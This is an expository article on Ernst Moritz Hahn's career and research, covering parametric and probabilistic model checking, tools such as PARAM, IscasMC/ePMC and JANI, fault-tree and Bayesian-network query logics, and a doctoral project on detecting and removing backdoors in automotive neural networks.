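# Ernst Moritz Hahn: career and research, from probabilistic model checking to reinforcement learning

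## Posts, co-authors and the field he works in

Ernst Moritz Hahn is a computer scientist who studies systems whose behavior depends partly on chance. The University of Twente, in Enschede, the Netherlands, lists him as an assistant professor in its Formal Methods and Tools group. Formal methods use logic and mathematics to prove that a system has some property, whereas testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 68 conference papers and 12 journal articles by Hahn from 2006 to 2025, all with at least one co-author.

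### Chance, choice and infinite runs

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. For example, a robot might carry parcels from a hall to a storeroom, past an open stairwell. On each attempt it reaches the storeroom with probability 0.8, stays in the hall with probability 0.1 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.1, after which it never moves again. The hall, the storeroom and the stairwell are the three states. The probabilities for the robot's next move depend only on where it is now, not on how many attempts have failed.

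Probabilistic model checking means computing, from a mathematical model of a system, the probability that a stated property holds. For example, a robot in a hall might have a 0.8 chance of reaching the storeroom on its next move, a 0.1 chance of staying put and a 0.1 chance of never getting there. If *x* is the probability that it eventually reaches the storeroom, then *x* = 0.8 + 0.1*x*, so *x* = 8/9, or about 0.89. A realistic model may have millions of states with an equation for each, and a program has to solve them together. The result covers every possible run of the model, including very rare ones that a simulation would probably miss, but it is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model.

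In a Markov decision process (MDP) an agent also chooses an action in each state. Suppose the robot can take a longer route that avoids the stairs, arriving with probability 0.5 and otherwise staying in the hall. The probability of reaching the storeroom now depends on the rule for choosing a route, so a model checker computes the best or worst probability over all possible rules. The long route is best for reaching the storeroom eventually, with probability 1, but the short route is better for reaching it on the first attempt, with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5. The right choice depends on the exact goal, which is a good reason to state goals in a precise language.

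Linear temporal logic (LTL) is such a language, for properties of infinite runs. It is built mainly from words like "always" and "eventually". "Always not in the stairwell, and always eventually in the storeroom" means that the robot never falls and keeps delivering forever. If the robot returns to the hall after each delivery and takes the short route, each delivery succeeds with probability 8/9, so ten in a row succeed with probability about 0.31 and an endless series has probability 0. On the long route, an endless series has probability 1.

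An omega-regular objective is a property of infinite runs that can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the run step by step. Every LTL property is omega-regular, but LTL cannot express some omega-regular properties, such as "the robot is in the hall at every second step, wherever it is in between". An automaton can easily check this one because it only has to track whether the current step is odd or even. Model checkers typically run the automaton alongside the model, which turns a question about infinite behaviour into one about reaching certain states, like the calculation of *x* above.

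### From Saarbrücken to Enschede

Hahn's earliest paper listed on dblp is *Towards a Unified Model-Based Safety Assessment* (2006), written with Thomas Peikenkamp and four others. By the summer of 2007 he was a teaching assistant at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. From May 2008 to April 2010 he held a stipend from a graduate school on performance guarantees for computer systems, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). He spent the last three months of the stipend on an exchange in Argentina.

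Hahn defended his doctoral thesis, *Model Checking Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Hahn, 2012), at Saarland on 21 December 2012. In the acknowledgements, he thanks his adviser, Holger Hermanns, for shaping his understanding of research, and Lijun Zhang for support in the early phase. Hermanns and Zhang were also his main co-authors in this period. With them and Björn Wachter, he published PARAM, a tool that computes probabilities as formulas in unknown parameters.

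Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford was one of Hahn's thesis examiners, and in 2013 he published with her and Frits Dannenberg, also of Oxford, on computing cumulative rewards. dblp lists Oxford's computer science department among his affiliations but gives no dates or job title, so it is unclear whether he held a post there.

Hahn held a Chinese Academy of Sciences fellowship for young international scientists from June 2013 to December 2016. The dblp database lists the academy's Institute of Software in Beijing among his affiliations. From December 2013 he also led a project, "Model Checking of Complex and Hybrid Stochastic Systems", on a grant from China's Research Fund for International Young Scientists. The fund extended the grant twice, raising it from 200,000 to 340,000 yuan a year the second time. Zhang remained a co-author, and Hahn also began publishing with Andrea Turrini and Sven Schewe.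 The group's tool IscasMC, later called ePMC, checks long-run properties and avoids a computationally demanding automaton construction where it can. Hahn also worked with Turrini, Zhang and Yuan Feng on model checking for quantum programs.

In 2017 Hahn was back at Saarland, teaching a course on quantitative model checking and one on data networks. In 2018 he was a guest instructor at the University of Liverpool, which dblp lists among his affiliations. He taught theory of computation at Queen's University Belfast in 2019 and 2020. dblp does not list Belfast, but he was also a personal tutor and supervised Bachelor projects there, which is more than a visiting lecturer would normally do. He has been at Twente since 2020.

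Hahn kept working with one group of co-authors through these last moves: Mateo Perez, Schewe, Fabio Somenzi, Ashutosh Trivedi and Dominik Wojtczak. The six published 15 conference papers together between 2019 and 2024, mostly on turning long-run properties into rewards that a learning agent can maximise. Hahn is listed first on all 15, but the names are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't show who did what.

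Hahn co-authored the reports on the 2019 and 2023 comparisons of tools for quantitative verification. His conference profile lists him as co-chair of the committee that evaluated the software behind papers at the VMCAI conference in 2025, and as a member of the programme committees of FM and FormaliSE in 2026.

### Neural networks for Audi

Some of Hahn's work at Twente concerns the safety of neural networks in cars and has little to do with Markov models. According to the University of Twente's project summary, *Development of methods and tools for AI safety verification*, the carmaker Audi funded a doctoral project from July 2021 to December 2025 on the safety of machine-learnt components in cars, mainly deep neural networks. Akshay Dhonthi was the doctoral candidate, Marieke Huisman the official supervisor and Hahn the daily supervisor. The plan was to test networks and measure their robustness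 before use, then monitor them on the road and raise an alarm when something goes wrong.

Dhonthi's thesis, *Safe Journeys* (2025), presents methods for finding and removing backdoors in neural networks and for improving the paths that a self-driving car plans. Its abstract does not include runtime monitoring among the solutions.

A backdoor in this sense is a hidden weakness in a trained network. In *AGNES*, Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023) describe it as a network's tendency to focus on image features that should be irrelevant to classification. For example, a network might classify stop signs correctly unless they carry a particular sticker. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to catch this, because the test images will seldom contain the sticker.

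The University of Twente lists three papers from 2023 and 2024 by Dhonthi, Hahn and Vahid Hashemi of Audi, two of them with a further co-author. One is on removing backdoors by retraining, another is *AGNES*, and the third is on planning paths under temporal logic specifications. The path-planning work is closer to Hahn's older interests. A planner that learns from human driving can produce routes that break road rules or ignore obstacles, and temporal logic, which includes LTL, is a natural way to write such rules down. Hashemi had already published with Hahn, Hermanns and Turrini in 2016, on Markov models whose probabilities are known only to lie within intervals.

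### Questions for fault trees

Hahn's other main collaboration at Twente is with Mariëlle Stoelinga and her doctoral student Stefano Nicoletti. They design languages for querying the models that engineers use to assess risk. Hahn became Nicoletti's day-to-day supervisor in September 2020.

A fault tree is a diagram of how small failures combine into the failure of a whole system. Its leaves are basic events. An AND-gate fails when all of its inputs fail, and an OR-gate fails when at least one does. Aviation and nuclear regulators in the United States require such trees, but Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2022) point out in *BFL* that engineers had no systematic way to run complex queries on them and had to alter the tree itself to explore a scenario.

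Boolean Fault tree Logic (BFL) lets engineers specify a scenario when they query a fault tree. The paper's example is about COVID-19 on construction sites. In one small part of the tree, the virus is present if an infected worker joins the team and detection fails, or if the team uses an infected object and disinfection fails. Each pair is a minimal cut set, a set of basic events that together cause the failure at the top, none of which can be left out. If an engineer asks for the minimal cut sets assuming that disinfection always works, only the first pair remains. If disinfection always fails, the infected object becomes a cut set by itself.

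Other formulas express whether one failure always leads to another, whether two failures can occur together, and whether two parts of the tree are independent, meaning that no basic event influences both. The answers are easy to see in the small example, but the full COVID-19 tree is harder to read because several basic events, such as the infected worker, occur in more than one place.

To answer a question, the algorithm translates the formula into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of a yes-or-no function. If the user lists which basic events have failed, the algorithm follows the matching path through the graph to a yes or a no. Without such a list, it collects every path that ends in yes to find all the combinations of failures that satisfy the formula. If the user's list does not satisfy the formula, the method also looks for a changed list that does, and shows how the failures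 then spread through the tree.

The design grew out of a series of questions to a practitioner from industry, which is a reasonable start but rather thin evidence that engineers in general will find the language easy to use. Nicoletti and colleagues deliberately left probabilities out of BFL because they wanted a simple base that they could extend. Extensions soon followed in 2023, when the three and Milan Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg published a probabilistic logic for fault trees and another logic for attack trees, which model deliberate attacks instead of accidental failures.

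### BayesL

BayesL, pronounced "Basil", applies the same approach to Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities. Arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others, and each quantity has a table of probabilities given the values of the quantities it directly depends on. *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) uses a textbook example throughout, in which a student's grade depends on the student's intelligence and the difficulty of the course, a test score depends on intelligence, and a recommendation letter depends on the grade.

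The language has three layers. The first computes probabilities and most likely explanations, for example how likely it is that a course was difficult, given a weak letter. The second compares such results with thresholds, which turns them into claims that are true or false. The third concerns the graph alone, and covers questions such as whether intelligence and the letter are independent once the grade is known. (They are, because intelligence affects the letter only through the grade.)

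What-if questions change an entry in a table, for example to see what would happen if high grades were more common than in the model. Supplying evidence, such as the fact that a student got a high grade, leaves the model unchanged. If an entry changes from *p* to *q*, the method multiplies the others in its row by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) so that the row still sums to 1. For an intelligent student on a difficult course, the chances of a high, medium and low grade are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising the first to 0.9 reduces the others to 0.06 and 0.04. The probability of a strong letter, given at least a medium grade and a good test score, is then about 0.81, so the claim that it is at least 0.7 holds.

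The first sample query in the paper is for the probability of a strong letter given a *high* grade, after the same change to the grades. This what-if question is uninformative because the letter depends only on the grade, so the change cannot affect the answer.

For a compound condition such as "at least a medium grade and a good test score", the algorithm adds nodes to the network that are true exactly when the condition is. Standard methods can then compute the probabilities. The prototype offers variable elimination, which is exact, and rejection sampling, which draws random cases and discards those that contradict the evidence. BayesL lets users state properties in terms of the network itself, whereas an earlier method by Salmani and Katoen translates the network into a Markov chain and requires users to state properties in terms of that chain.

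Nicoletti and colleagues tried the prototype on seven networks with 5 to 1,041 variables. Many queries took less than a second on a laptop, including nearly all those on a 76-variable network for diagnosing printer problems in Windows 95. Queries for the most likely explanation were much harder. On the largest network, a model for diagnosing neuromuscular disease, the exact method took 152 seconds to find the most probable values of just two variables. It ran out of memory when used to find the most probable values of all the variables, given one severe finding.

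Sampling did finish that last query, in 118 seconds, but I would not put much weight on its answer.

The severe finding has a probability of 0.01, so only about 100,000 of the ten million samples remain, spread over the possible combinations of more than a thousand variables. The most frequent combination among them may not be the most probable one.

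## Saarland: probabilities as formulas in unknown parameters

A model checker normally needs a number for every probability in a model, and engineers often don't have one. In a parametric Markov chain, the probabilities may contain unknowns, called parameters, so the result is a formula. Such a chain has finitely many states, a starting state, a finite set of parameters and, for each pair of states, a rational function of the parameters (one polynomial divided by another). Substituting values for the parameters gives an ordinary Markov chain if every probability then lies between 0 and 1 and no state's outgoing probabilities add up to more than 1.

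Suppose a sender transmits a message over an unreliable link, and the first attempt succeeds with probability *x*. If it fails, the sender enters a retry state, where each attempt also succeeds with probability *x*. After each failure there, the sender tries again with probability *r* and otherwise drops the message. The retry state therefore leads to delivery with probability *x*, back to itself with probability (1 − *x*)*r*, and to a lost message with probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *r*). The task is to find the probability of delivery for all *x* and *r* at once.

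### Removing states one at a time

Conrado Daws solved this problem in 2004 by borrowing a method from automata theory. He treated each probability as a letter, so that every run of the chain is a word. A standard algorithm then produces a regular expression, a pattern that matches exactly the words of the runs that reach the target. In the example, *d* stands for immediate delivery, *a* for a first failure, *c* for another round in the retry state and *b* for delivery from there. The pattern is "*d*, or *a* followed by any number of *c*'s and then *b*". The last step turns the pattern into arithmetic. "Or" becomes addition, "followed by" becomes multiplication, and "any number of *c*'s" becomes 1 + *c* + *c*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *c*).

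The weakness of this method is that the pattern can be very long. A regular expression cannot refer back to an earlier part, so a part needed in two places must be written out twice. For a chain of *n* states without loops, one can build the patterns by splitting every path between two states at its middle state. There are up to *n* possible middle states, and each requires two patterns for paths half as long, so every halving multiplies the length by about 2*n*. After log *n* halvings the length is n^Θ(log n), that is, *n* to a power that grows in proportion to log *n*. Gruber and Johannsen proved in 2008 that for some automata even the shortest pattern is this long.

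Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang (2010), in *Probabilistic reachability for parametric Markov models*, do without the pattern. They remove states one at a time and update the probabilities at once. Suppose a run can go from one state to another directly, with probability *d*, or through a third state. It enters the third state with probability *a*, stays there for another step with probability *c* and leaves for its destination with probability *b*. Removing the third state changes the direct probability to

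*d* + *ab*/(1 − *c*)

because the run may loop zero, one, two or more times on the way, and *ab* + *acb* + *accb* + … adds up to the fraction. After this update for every pair of neighbours, the state can go and the probability of reaching the target stays the same.

In the example, only the retry state has to go. Here *d* = *x*, *a* = 1 − *x*, *b* = *x* and *c* = (1 − *x*)*r*, so the probability of delivery is

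*x* + (1 − *x*)*x*/(1 − (1 − *x*)*r*)

or about 0.978 for *x* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5. The formula also answers the reverse question. For *r* = 0.5 it simplifies to *x*(3 − *x*)/(1 + *x*), which reaches 0.99 when *x* is about 0.863, so an engineer who needs 99% delivery knows how good the link has to be. This is the main selling point in the tool paper, *PARAM* (2010): one expensive analysis makes the results for individual parameter values cheap, and computer algebra software can then search the formula for the best or worst values.

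The formula can be wrong at extreme parameter values. If *r* = 1, the sender never gives up and the formula simplifies to 1. That is right for every *x* above 0 but wrong for *x* = 0, where no message ever arrives. Hahn and colleagues guarantee the formula only for values at which the target remains reachable from every state left in the model.

They acknowledge that their method is no better than Daws's in the worst case, because the final formula can still have size n^O(log n). Its practical advantage comes from cancelling common factors after every step. For a server that polls eight workstations in turn, Daws's pattern has length 32,011, while the formula has 15 terms. With four workstations, the figures are 191 and 7.

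The worst case occurs when nothing cancels, essentially when every transition has its own parameter. Hahn and colleagues call such models "pathological", since designers seldom vary more than a few parameters. I find that reasonable, but even a model with few parameters and few states can be slow to analyse. PARAM took 98 seconds on a model with two parameters and only 77 states, of a protocol for sharing a resource between two processes.

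### Merging states first

Before removing states, PARAM can also shrink a model by merging states that behave alike. Roughly, it can merge two states if a run that leaves their group has the same chance of moving to each of the other groups from either state.

The most striking results are for Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it randomly among members of a group. The two parameters are the share of dishonest members and the probability that a member forwards the message to another member instead of delivering it. Hahn and colleagues computed the probability that the dishonest members observe the real sender more often than anyone else. One version of the model had 19,192 states. Merging states reduced these to 33 and cut elimination time from 504 seconds to almost zero. PARAM could not solve another version, with 989,309 states, within an hour unless it merged states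 first. Merging took 26 seconds and left 367 states, and elimination then took 259 seconds.

Merging works unusually well on Crowds. With the number of routes fixed at three, the model shrank to 33 states whether the group had 5 honest members or 20, because group size affected only the probabilities. Merging removed no states from a model of Zeroconf, a protocol that lets devices choose their own network addresses.

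### When an agent also chooses

In a parametric MDP, the best action may depend on the parameters. In an example by Hahn and colleagues, one action reaches the target with probability 1/2 and another with probability *x*. The second is better only when *x* is above 1/2, so no single rational function gives the best achievable probability for every *x*.

Their first technique encoded the choices as extra parameters that could only be 0 or 1. PARAM removed states as usual and then tried every allowed setting of the extra parameters left in the formula. The number of settings can grow exponentially with the number of choices. The technique handled a file-transfer model with over 1,000 extra parameters, but largely because merging states eliminated them. Without merging, PARAM did not finish analysing any version of that model within an hour. A later release dropped support for models with such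 choices, and the early technique "did not work anyway", according to Saarland University's *PARAM Tool Homepage*.

*Synthesis for PCTL in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Han and Zhang, 2011) replaced it with a search over boxes of parameter values (intervals for one parameter, rectangles for two, and so on). PCTL is a logic for stating limits on probabilities, and the aim is to find the parameter values that make such a statement true.

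In his thesis, Hahn describes a version of the procedure. It first finds the best actions at the centre of a box, using ordinary numbers. Fixing these actions leaves a parametric Markov chain, and removing its states gives a formula. A solver then checks whether any other action would be better anywhere in the box. If not, the formula is valid for the whole box. Otherwise the procedure splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half. In the example with 1/2 and *x*, the box from 0 to 1 fails, but its two halves succeed, with the formulas 1/2 and *x*. Rectangles cannot exactly fill an area with a curved edge, so the procedure stops once the undecided part is small enough.

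### The thesis: chance in continuous systems

Hermanns, Martin Fränzle and Kwiatkowska examined the thesis. Only one chapter is about parameters. The main subject is stochastic hybrid systems, which combine discrete switching, continuous change over time and chance. The running example is a thermostat that switches between heating and cooling while the temperature changes continuously. It occasionally runs a check, which leads to an error with probability 0.05 and back to heating with probability 0.95.

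The thermostat has infinitely many states, since temperature and time can take any value in a range. Solvers for hybrid systems without chance already existed, and some could produce a finite model that covers everything the real system can do. Hahn's method makes use of them:

1. It replaces each random transition with several separate ones that have labels but no probabilities. The check, for example, becomes one transition to heating and one to the error.
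2. An existing solver, PHAVer, groups the infinitely many states into finitely many.
3. The labels show which transitions in the finite model came from the same random event, so the method can put the probabilities back.
4. The result is an MDP, in which the choices stand for everything that is neither fixed nor random, such as the exact moment of switching. The highest probability of an error in this MDP is a safe upper bound for the real system.

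The finite model includes every possible behaviour of the real system, so its bound is never below the true maximum. The bound may be too high because the model can also include impossible behaviour. In five time units, the thermostat has time for only one check, so the true maximum is 0.05. The finite model tracks time only approximately and allows a second check, which gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. This proves that the risk is below 10%, but not that it is below 6%. A coarser grouping of states gave only the trivial bound of 1.

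Hahn then replaces 0.05 with an unknown *x*, and the bound becomes *x* + (1 − *x*)*x*. Keeping it below 0.05 requires an *x* of at most about 0.025. For other time limits, the thesis gives the general form (1 − *x*)^n · *x*. This must be a slip, because that expression can never exceed *x*, yet the thesis's own bound for *x* = 0.05 and 20 time units is 0.370. The chance of at least one failure in *n* checks, 1 − (1 − *x*)^n, gives 0.370 for *x* = 0.05 and *n* = 9.

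In a second example, a water tank has a pump that receives its commands over a wireless network, sometimes with an extra delay. The two parameters are the probabilities of a long delay when the tank is filling and when it is draining. Hahn uses the boxes to map the values for which the probability of too much or too little water stays below 0.3, leaving at most 3% of the map undecided. The real tank stays below this limit wherever the finite model does, and might still be safe where the model exceeds it.

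Hahn presents this as the first practical automatic method for systems that combine chance, unresolved choices and general continuous change. The software, ProHVer, consists of a modified PHAVer and a component that computes the probabilities. The chapter on the basic method builds mainly on two joint papers from 2010 and 2011. Hahn states that his main contribution to them was implementing the technique and selecting and preparing most of the case studies.

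### PARAM's successors

PRISM, a well-known probabilistic model checker, now includes PARAM's techniques. Its developers re-implemented them for Markov chains in discrete and continuous time and for MDPs, according to the manual page *Parametric Model Checking*. The formulas for Markov chains are exact, but to decide whether a condition holds throughout a box, PRISM tests only the corners and a few random points, five by default. It could therefore miss a small violation inside the box that a sound solver would catch.

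In 2015, Dehnert, Junges and colleagues in Aachen published a faster tool, *PROPhESY*. It also removes states one at a time, but it keeps polynomials partly factorised, which makes common factors easier to cancel. On a file-transfer model with 20,744 states, PROPhESY took 8 seconds to compute the formula, PARAM took 32 and PRISM took 1,237. The group also found that PARAM gave wrong results on some case studies under certain settings. Once it has computed the formula, PROPhESY can divide the parameter values into safe and unsafe regions and use a solver to certify each one. For many test models it classified over 90% of the values within a minute, though it could only do this for one or two parameters. Four members of the group later published Storm, a general probabilistic model checker, in 2017.

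All these tools store a formula as one polynomial divided by another. In 2018, Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, in *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains*, proposed storing it instead as a circuit, a network of operations such as addition and multiplication. Each intermediate result is a node in the network, and any later formula that uses it points to that node. This avoids the repetition that made Daws's patterns so long. It also removes the need to cancel common factors, because combining two formulas only takes a new node. A circuit may have millions of nodes, too many for a person to read as a formula, but a computer can still evaluate it quickly.

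Gainer and colleagues built this into ePMC, the model checker Hahn had developed with co-authors in Beijing, and report that it ran 20 to 120 times faster than with fractions. For a Crowds model with 111,294 states, computing the formula and evaluating it for 361 combinations of parameter values took 5 seconds with circuits and 160 seconds with fractions. With about two million states, the version with fractions ran out of memory, while the version with circuits took 73 seconds.

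Circuits were not always the best choice. For a polling server with nine stations, they ran out of memory, whereas PRISM took 10 seconds to solve the model numerically for each combination in turn. The order in which states are eliminated also matters. On one file-transfer model, working backwards from the target took 4 seconds, but a random order ran out of memory.

### Parameter synthesis in 2025 and 2026

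Many questions about parameters can be answered without a formula. For example, a bound that holds across a whole box of parameter values can be enough to show that a system is safe for every value in it. Parameter lifting, which Quatmann and colleagues introduced in 2016, finds such a bound by letting each state use its own value of the parameter, either the lowest or the highest in the box. This turns the parametric chain into an ordinary MDP, whose lowest and highest probabilities enclose those of the chain for every value in the box.

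The bounds can be loose. If success takes one step with probability *x* and then another with probability 1 − *x*, the true probability of success is at most 0.25. But for *x* between 0.3 and 0.7, lifting can set *x* to 0.7 in the first step and 0.3 in the second, which gives a bound of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds but take more work. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) develops finer abstractions of the chain. It cites the method behind PARAM and two papers by Gainer, Hahn and Schewe.

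Work from 2026 covers more kinds of models and uses quite different mathematics. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) deals with deadlines in models that combine continuous time with choices. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026), which cites both PARAM's method and the 2011 paper, uses approximations that are close to the true value with a stated level of confidence. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (2026) is named after a standard way to estimate from sampled runs how an average outcome changes with a parameter. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) also cites the 2011 paper. A supermartingale certificate assigns a number to each state so that the expected number never rises from one step to the next, which makes it possible to prove a limit on the probability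 of reaching a bad state.

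## Beijing: checking long-run properties without full determinisation

A model checker checks a long-run property by running an automaton alongside the model. This becomes difficult when the right move for the automaton depends on what the model will do next. Hahn worked on this problem with co-authors in Beijing and Liverpool from 2013, the year his Chinese Academy of Sciences fellowship began.

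Suppose a robot leaves the hall (*a*) for room *b* with probability 1/3 or room *c* with probability 2/3, then returns to the hall, and repeats this forever. The property to check is that it visits both rooms infinitely often. The robot has endless chances to visit each room, so the probability is 1, and any sound method must find this answer.

### Why guessing fails when chance is involved

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. A generalised Büchi automaton has several sets of accepting transitions and must take transitions from each set infinitely often. If the automaton has a choice of transitions, it accepts the run when at least one series of choices meets this condition.

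*Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (Hahn, Li and colleagues, 2013) uses a three-state automaton that fits the robot's property. It starts in state *x*. On reading *a*, it moves either to *y*, where it can only read *c*, or to *z*, where it can only read *b*. Reading that letter returns it to *x*. One accepting set contains the move from *x* to *y*, and the other contains the move from *z* back to *x*. In effect, the automaton guesses the next room while the robot is still in the hall, and gets stuck if the guess is wrong.

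Such guesses are harmless without probabilities, because an ordinary model checker checks whether a bad run exists and can pick the run and the matching guesses together. With probabilities, treating each guess as one more action for the agent can give the wrong answer, because the agent must choose *y* or *z* before the robot's random move. The best guess is right with probability 2/3, so the probability of guessing right forever is 0, although the true answer is 1.

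The standard solution is determinisation, which converts the automaton into one that never guesses. For finite runs, tracking the set of states the automaton could be in is enough. For infinite runs, it is not enough, because the set {*y*, *z*} does not show whether the accepting transitions so far belong to one series of guesses that still continues or to many that each got stuck. Safra's 1988 construction therefore keeps a tree of sets. Variants of it produce a Rabin automaton, which can also require that certain transitions occur only finitely often.

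Determinising a generalised Büchi automaton with *n* states and *k* accepting sets can produce an automaton with n^O(k·n) states. Hahn and colleagues quote Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, who described Safra's determinisation construction as "notoriously resistant to efficient implementations".

### Deciding only what is needed

At the CONCUR conference in 2015, Hahn, Guangyuan Li, Schewe, Turrini and Zhang presented a method that avoids most of this work. It relies on the fact that a run of a finite Markov chain ends up, with probability 1, in a bottom component, a group of states that it can never leave and in which it takes every transition infinitely often. Once a run of the model combined with a deterministic automaton has entered such a component, it satisfies the property with probability 1 or 0.

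Hahn and colleagues proved that this also holds when the automaton tracks only the set of possible states. Full determinisation would therefore add only a yes-or-no answer for each bottom component. They obtain these answers in stages, passing only undecided components to the next stage.

The *subset construction*, which comes first, tracks the set of possible states and counts accepting steps in two ways. The upper approximation counts a step if at least one of the possible moves is accepting, and the lower approximation counts it only if all of them are. A component is good if it contains steps from every accepting set even under the lower approximation, and bad if at least one accepting set has no steps in it even under the upper approximation. The robot's component is undecided because, on reading *a*, the automaton can move from *x* to *y* or to *z*, and only the move to *y* is accepting.

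The *breakpoint construction* also marks the possible states that the automaton can reach through an accepting transition. When every possible state is marked, the construction reaches a breakpoint, clears the marks and moves to the next accepting set. If there are infinitely many breakpoints, some series of guesses succeeds. In the example, reading *a* gives the set {*y*, *z*}, with *y* marked. If the robot goes to room *c*, only the guess *y* survives, so every remaining state is marked and a breakpoint occurs. If it goes to room *b*, the mark is lost and the wait for a breakpoint starts again. After the breakpoint in room *c*, the next one comes when the robot visits room *b*. Both kinds of breakpoint occur infinitely often with probability 1, so the component is good and the method finds the right answer.

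A component is bad if it has no breakpoints and its marks keep dying out. But sometimes the marks survive without ever covering the whole set. One example is the property "from some point on, always *b*". Its automaton stays in one state and at some point moves for good to a second, where it can only read *b* and every transition is accepting. In a component where *b* occurs at every step, the automaton could still be in the first state at any time. That state never gets a mark, so there is never a breakpoint, even though the property holds.

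The *multi-breakpoint construction* settles such cases by starting again from one possible state at a time. Starting from the committed state alone produces a breakpoint at every step, which shows that the component is good. If no starting state works, the component is bad. Alternatively, a model checker can build a Rabin automaton for the undecided component only.

In an MDP, the counterpart of a bottom component is a group of states in which the agent can choose to stay forever. The stages are the same, but the last one may take more attempts. In an example by Hahn and colleagues, a group of three states is good, but the construction can establish this from only one of the three, and only if it starts from the right automaton state.

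A breakpoint construction records whether each of the *n* automaton states is absent, present and unmarked, or present and marked. This gives at most 3^n combinations for each of the *k* accepting sets, hence the bound of O(*k*·3^n) states. For *n* = 10 and *k* = 2, ignoring constant factors, this is about 118,000 states, compared with 10^20 for full determinisation. These are worst cases, and real automata are usually far smaller. The Büchi automaton can itself be exponentially larger than the LTL formula, so the worst case for MDPs remains doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which no algorithm can avoid.

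The subset and breakpoint parts also combine into a single automaton that makes only one nondeterministic choice, when it jumps from one part to the other. Hahn later reused this idea for reinforcement learning.

### IscasMC, a model checker in the browser

In the 2014 paper *ISCASMC*, Hahn, Yi Li of Peking University and colleagues presented a tool based on this method. Users wrote or uploaded a model in a web browser and a server in Beijing did the computation, so they could start an analysis even from a phone. Guests could try most features with short time limits. People who did not know LTL could pick a ready-made pattern, for example that one event always follows another, and fill in the events. The server also logged every internal error so that the developers could reproduce it.

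This version did not yet have the multi-breakpoint construction. For components that the first two stages left undecided, it used Rabin determinisation. The paper compares IscasMC with PRISM on one model, a variant of a queue-like process, and three properties:

| Property | IscasMC: time | IscasMC: automaton states | Deciding stage | PRISM: time | PRISM: automaton states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
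| "Until" | 1 s | 2 | Subset | 24 s | 12 |
| "Always eventually", with "and" | 1 s | 6 | Breakpoint | 365 s | 77,775 |
| "Always eventually", with "or" | 1 s | 8 | Rabin | 34 s | 4,110 |

On the second property, the combination of model and automaton had 825 states in both tools, so PRISM must have spent most of its extra six minutes building an automaton of which it used only a tiny part. Determinisation can therefore dominate the running time, and avoiding it can make checking much faster. How often this happens is unclear from this comparison, because IscasMC's developers chose both the model and the properties.

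In the later paper on the method, Hahn and colleagues tested it more broadly, generating 100 random formulas of each size from 2 to 30 for a model of a Google file server. IscasMC was about as fast as PRISM on short formulas and did relatively better on long ones. The differences were smaller than in the table, but they are more informative about typical use because the formulas weren't picked by hand. On a model of two workstation clusters, they checked whether a given number of failures occurs in the left cluster before any occur in the right. For 11 failures, IscasMC took 3 seconds and PRISM took 95. For 12 or more, PRISM produced no result, while IscasMC took at most 9 seconds.

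The multi-breakpoint construction was not always faster than a Rabin automaton for the undecided parts. For one property of a mutual exclusion protocol, which stops processes from using a shared resource at the same time, the multi-breakpoint version took 136 seconds on the largest model, while the Rabin version took 91 seconds. For another property, the multi-breakpoint version took 29 seconds, while the Rabin version exceeded the limit of 30 minutes or 4 gigabytes of memory. These figures are for the versions that store every state individually. Hahn and colleagues explain that the multi-breakpoint construction can be slower when it has to try many starting points and Safra's trees stay very small, with three or four nodes.

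### ePMC and its extensions

IscasMC grew into ePMC, which has a small core and keeps most of its functions in plug-ins. Separate plug-ins read models, check particular kinds of property and analyse graphs, so a researcher can add an experimental feature without changing the rest. According to the project's description, ePMC handles continuous-time Markov chains and games with several players as well as ordinary Markov chains and MDPs.

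The IscasMC paper included plans to support quantum Markov chains, in which transitions carry operations on a quantum state instead of plain probabilities. Hahn, Turrini and Zhang did this with Yuan Feng in QPMC, a model checker for quantum programs and protocols published in 2015. In 2017, Feng, Hahn, Turrini and Ying extended the approach to omega-regular properties.

In *EPMC Gets Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, Fu, Hahn and colleagues (2022) also added a logic for statements about both probability and what the agents in a system know. Their tool, EPMC-petl, has an exact algorithm, which passes the problem to a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, and an approximate one, which uses a sampling search that concentrates on promising choices.

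A method from the University of York is also called ePMC, short for efficient parametric model checking. *About ePMC*, by Calinescu, Paterson and Johnson, describes how it computes formulas in advance for components that recur in one kind of software, then reuses them to compare designs. The method is unrelated to the Beijing tool, though its subject is close to Hahn's earlier work on PARAM.

### JANI, a shared format for models

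Most probabilistic model checkers had their own input language, so it was hard to run the same model in two tools. Writing a program to read another tool's language takes time and seldom leads to a publication. In 2017, Budde, Dehnert and colleagues proposed a common format in *JANI*. The six authors included Hahn, Turrini and developers of competing tools.

A JANI model describes automata that run in parallel and share variables, much as in PRISM's language. The main difference is that JANI is meant for programs to read rather than for people to write. It uses JSON, a simple text format that most programming languages can process. Every formula is stored as a tree, so a tool does not have to work out the order of operations. The core specification fits on five printed pages. JANI also defines messages that let one program start an analysis in another and collect the results.

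IscasMC provided the official converter between PRISM's language and JANI, in both directions. This let every tool that could read JANI use PRISM's large collection of case studies. Using JANI doesn't seem to slow tools down much, since Storm built the state spaces of four test models about as fast from JANI files as from PRISM files.

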